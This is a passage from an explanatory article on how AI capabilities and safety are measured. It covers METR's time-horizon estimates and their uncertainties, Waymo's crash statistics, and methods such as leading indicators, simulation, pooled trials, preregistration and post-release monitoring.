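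According to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, the organization has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has only guessed how long a person would need. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how hard this makes forecasting. In January, her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, the result for Opus 4.6 had convinced her that this was much too low. The 27-hour figure in November is close to her January forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

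The human times are uncertain even when METR has measured them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that if the times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people usually differ, time horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could become 12 or 62. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the estimates by 28% to 47%.

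The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that doubles every model's time horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. A bias that affects only the longer tasks could still distort the trend. For example, METR may have recruited stronger programmers for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

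Tasks without a checkable answer are harder still. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based on coding tasks may therefore overstate what a model can do in jobs that depend on judgment.

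*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison isn't entirely fair to METR, because Naam estimated the horizons from another capability index and the companies' tasks were much messier. But gaps this large are a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to AI.

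### Harm, private results and repeatability

Unlike a benchmark, a real-world test can hurt people, and an evaluator can measure a death rate directly only by waiting for deaths to occur. Medical trials usually limit this risk by starting with a few volunteers and expanding if they do well. A robotaxi company can similarly start in one city with safety drivers, but pedestrians and other drivers haven't volunteered, and the early stages are too small to reveal the rarest failures.

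Waymo's record is unusually easy to check. NHTSA requires companies that operate automated vehicles to report crashes, including many with only minor damage. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so other researchers can redo the calculation.

Companies that use AI in offices and laboratories mostly decide what to publish. OpenAI and Google chose to release the figures on their own work, and METR's study of Anthropic appeared with most of its strongest evidence removed. Selective publication can make a useless product look good. If 20 companies each test a tool that has no effect, the chance that at least one gets a statistically significant result is about 64%. Readers who see only that company's report will think the tool works, or that it does harm.

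As with Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, even some of METR's computer-based tests can be impossible to repeat. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it did not re-estimate any model from before 2023. Many older models were no longer available or no longer worked with its test setup, so a researcher who doubts an old result may be unable to run the same model again.

### Ways to learn sooner

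An evaluator can get results earlier by counting a more common outcome. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths on US roads, so an evaluator could show that a fleet matches the human injury rate after about 3.9 million miles without an injury, compared with 275 million miles without a death for the death rate. This approach assumes that the common outcome and the rare one change together.

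Waymo's data allow a partial check of whether the rate of injury crashes, an early indicator, predicts the rate of serious ones. Waymo's cars had 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had. At the same ratio, they would have had about ten serious-injury crashes, but they had three. The early indicator understated the cars' safety. It could overstate the safety of a car that avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at high speed.

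Simulation lets developers study deadly situations without putting anybody in danger. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that Waymo's cars will prevent deaths, but the simulations included only crashes that people had caused or failed to avoid, so they can't reveal a new kind of crash that only software would cause.

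Developers can test a simulator by having it predict something they can soon measure. For example, Waymo could publish a prediction of how many injury crashes of each type its cars will have over the next 50 million miles, then compare it with police reports. A good match would support the simulator's predictions about common crashes more than its predictions about fatal ones, which involve higher speeds and rarer mistakes.

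Laboratories can get a large enough sample by pooling their results. Six laboratories that each ran the same trial with 144 novices would together have the about 860 participants needed to tell 5% from 10%. But if they used different models, they would learn only whether AI helped on average, not which model helped.

An average can also hide a bad update. Suppose the older versions of a car's software had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 200 million miles, and the newest version has had 1.2 per million over 20 million. Its crash rate is twice as high, but the combined rate has only risen from 0.6 to 0.65.

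Researchers can *preregister* a trial by publishing the main outcome and the analysis before they see the results. This stops them from choosing whichever outcome looks best afterwards. They can also commit in advance to when they will check the results. If they check a trial of a useless tool five times, and stop as soon as one check is significant, their risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Waymo says it publishes its human comparison rates in advance and waits to compare an outcome until it estimates there are enough miles to detect a difference.

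Researchers who preregister an AI trial also have to decide in advance what to do when a better model comes out during the trial. If they keep the old model, the result may be out of date by the time they publish it, but if they switch, they can no longer tell which model produced the effect. A reasonable compromise is to randomly assign some later participants to the old model and some to the new one, but this requires more people.

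Evaluators can also keep monitoring after release, the only one of these methods that tracks the product people are using. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that regulators could adapt as evidence accumulated, because they expected some uncertainty to remain whatever tests developers used. Waiting for certainty can also cause harm. Waymo cites a later RAND study in which releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

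Monitoring finds a problem only after it has hurt people. Waymo's fleet currently has about 2.6 injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, the company would need about four weeks to have an 80% chance of noticing from the crash count alone, and by then there would have been about ten extra crashes. Serious crashes happen about once every 90 million miles, so detecting a doubling in the same way would take almost five years.
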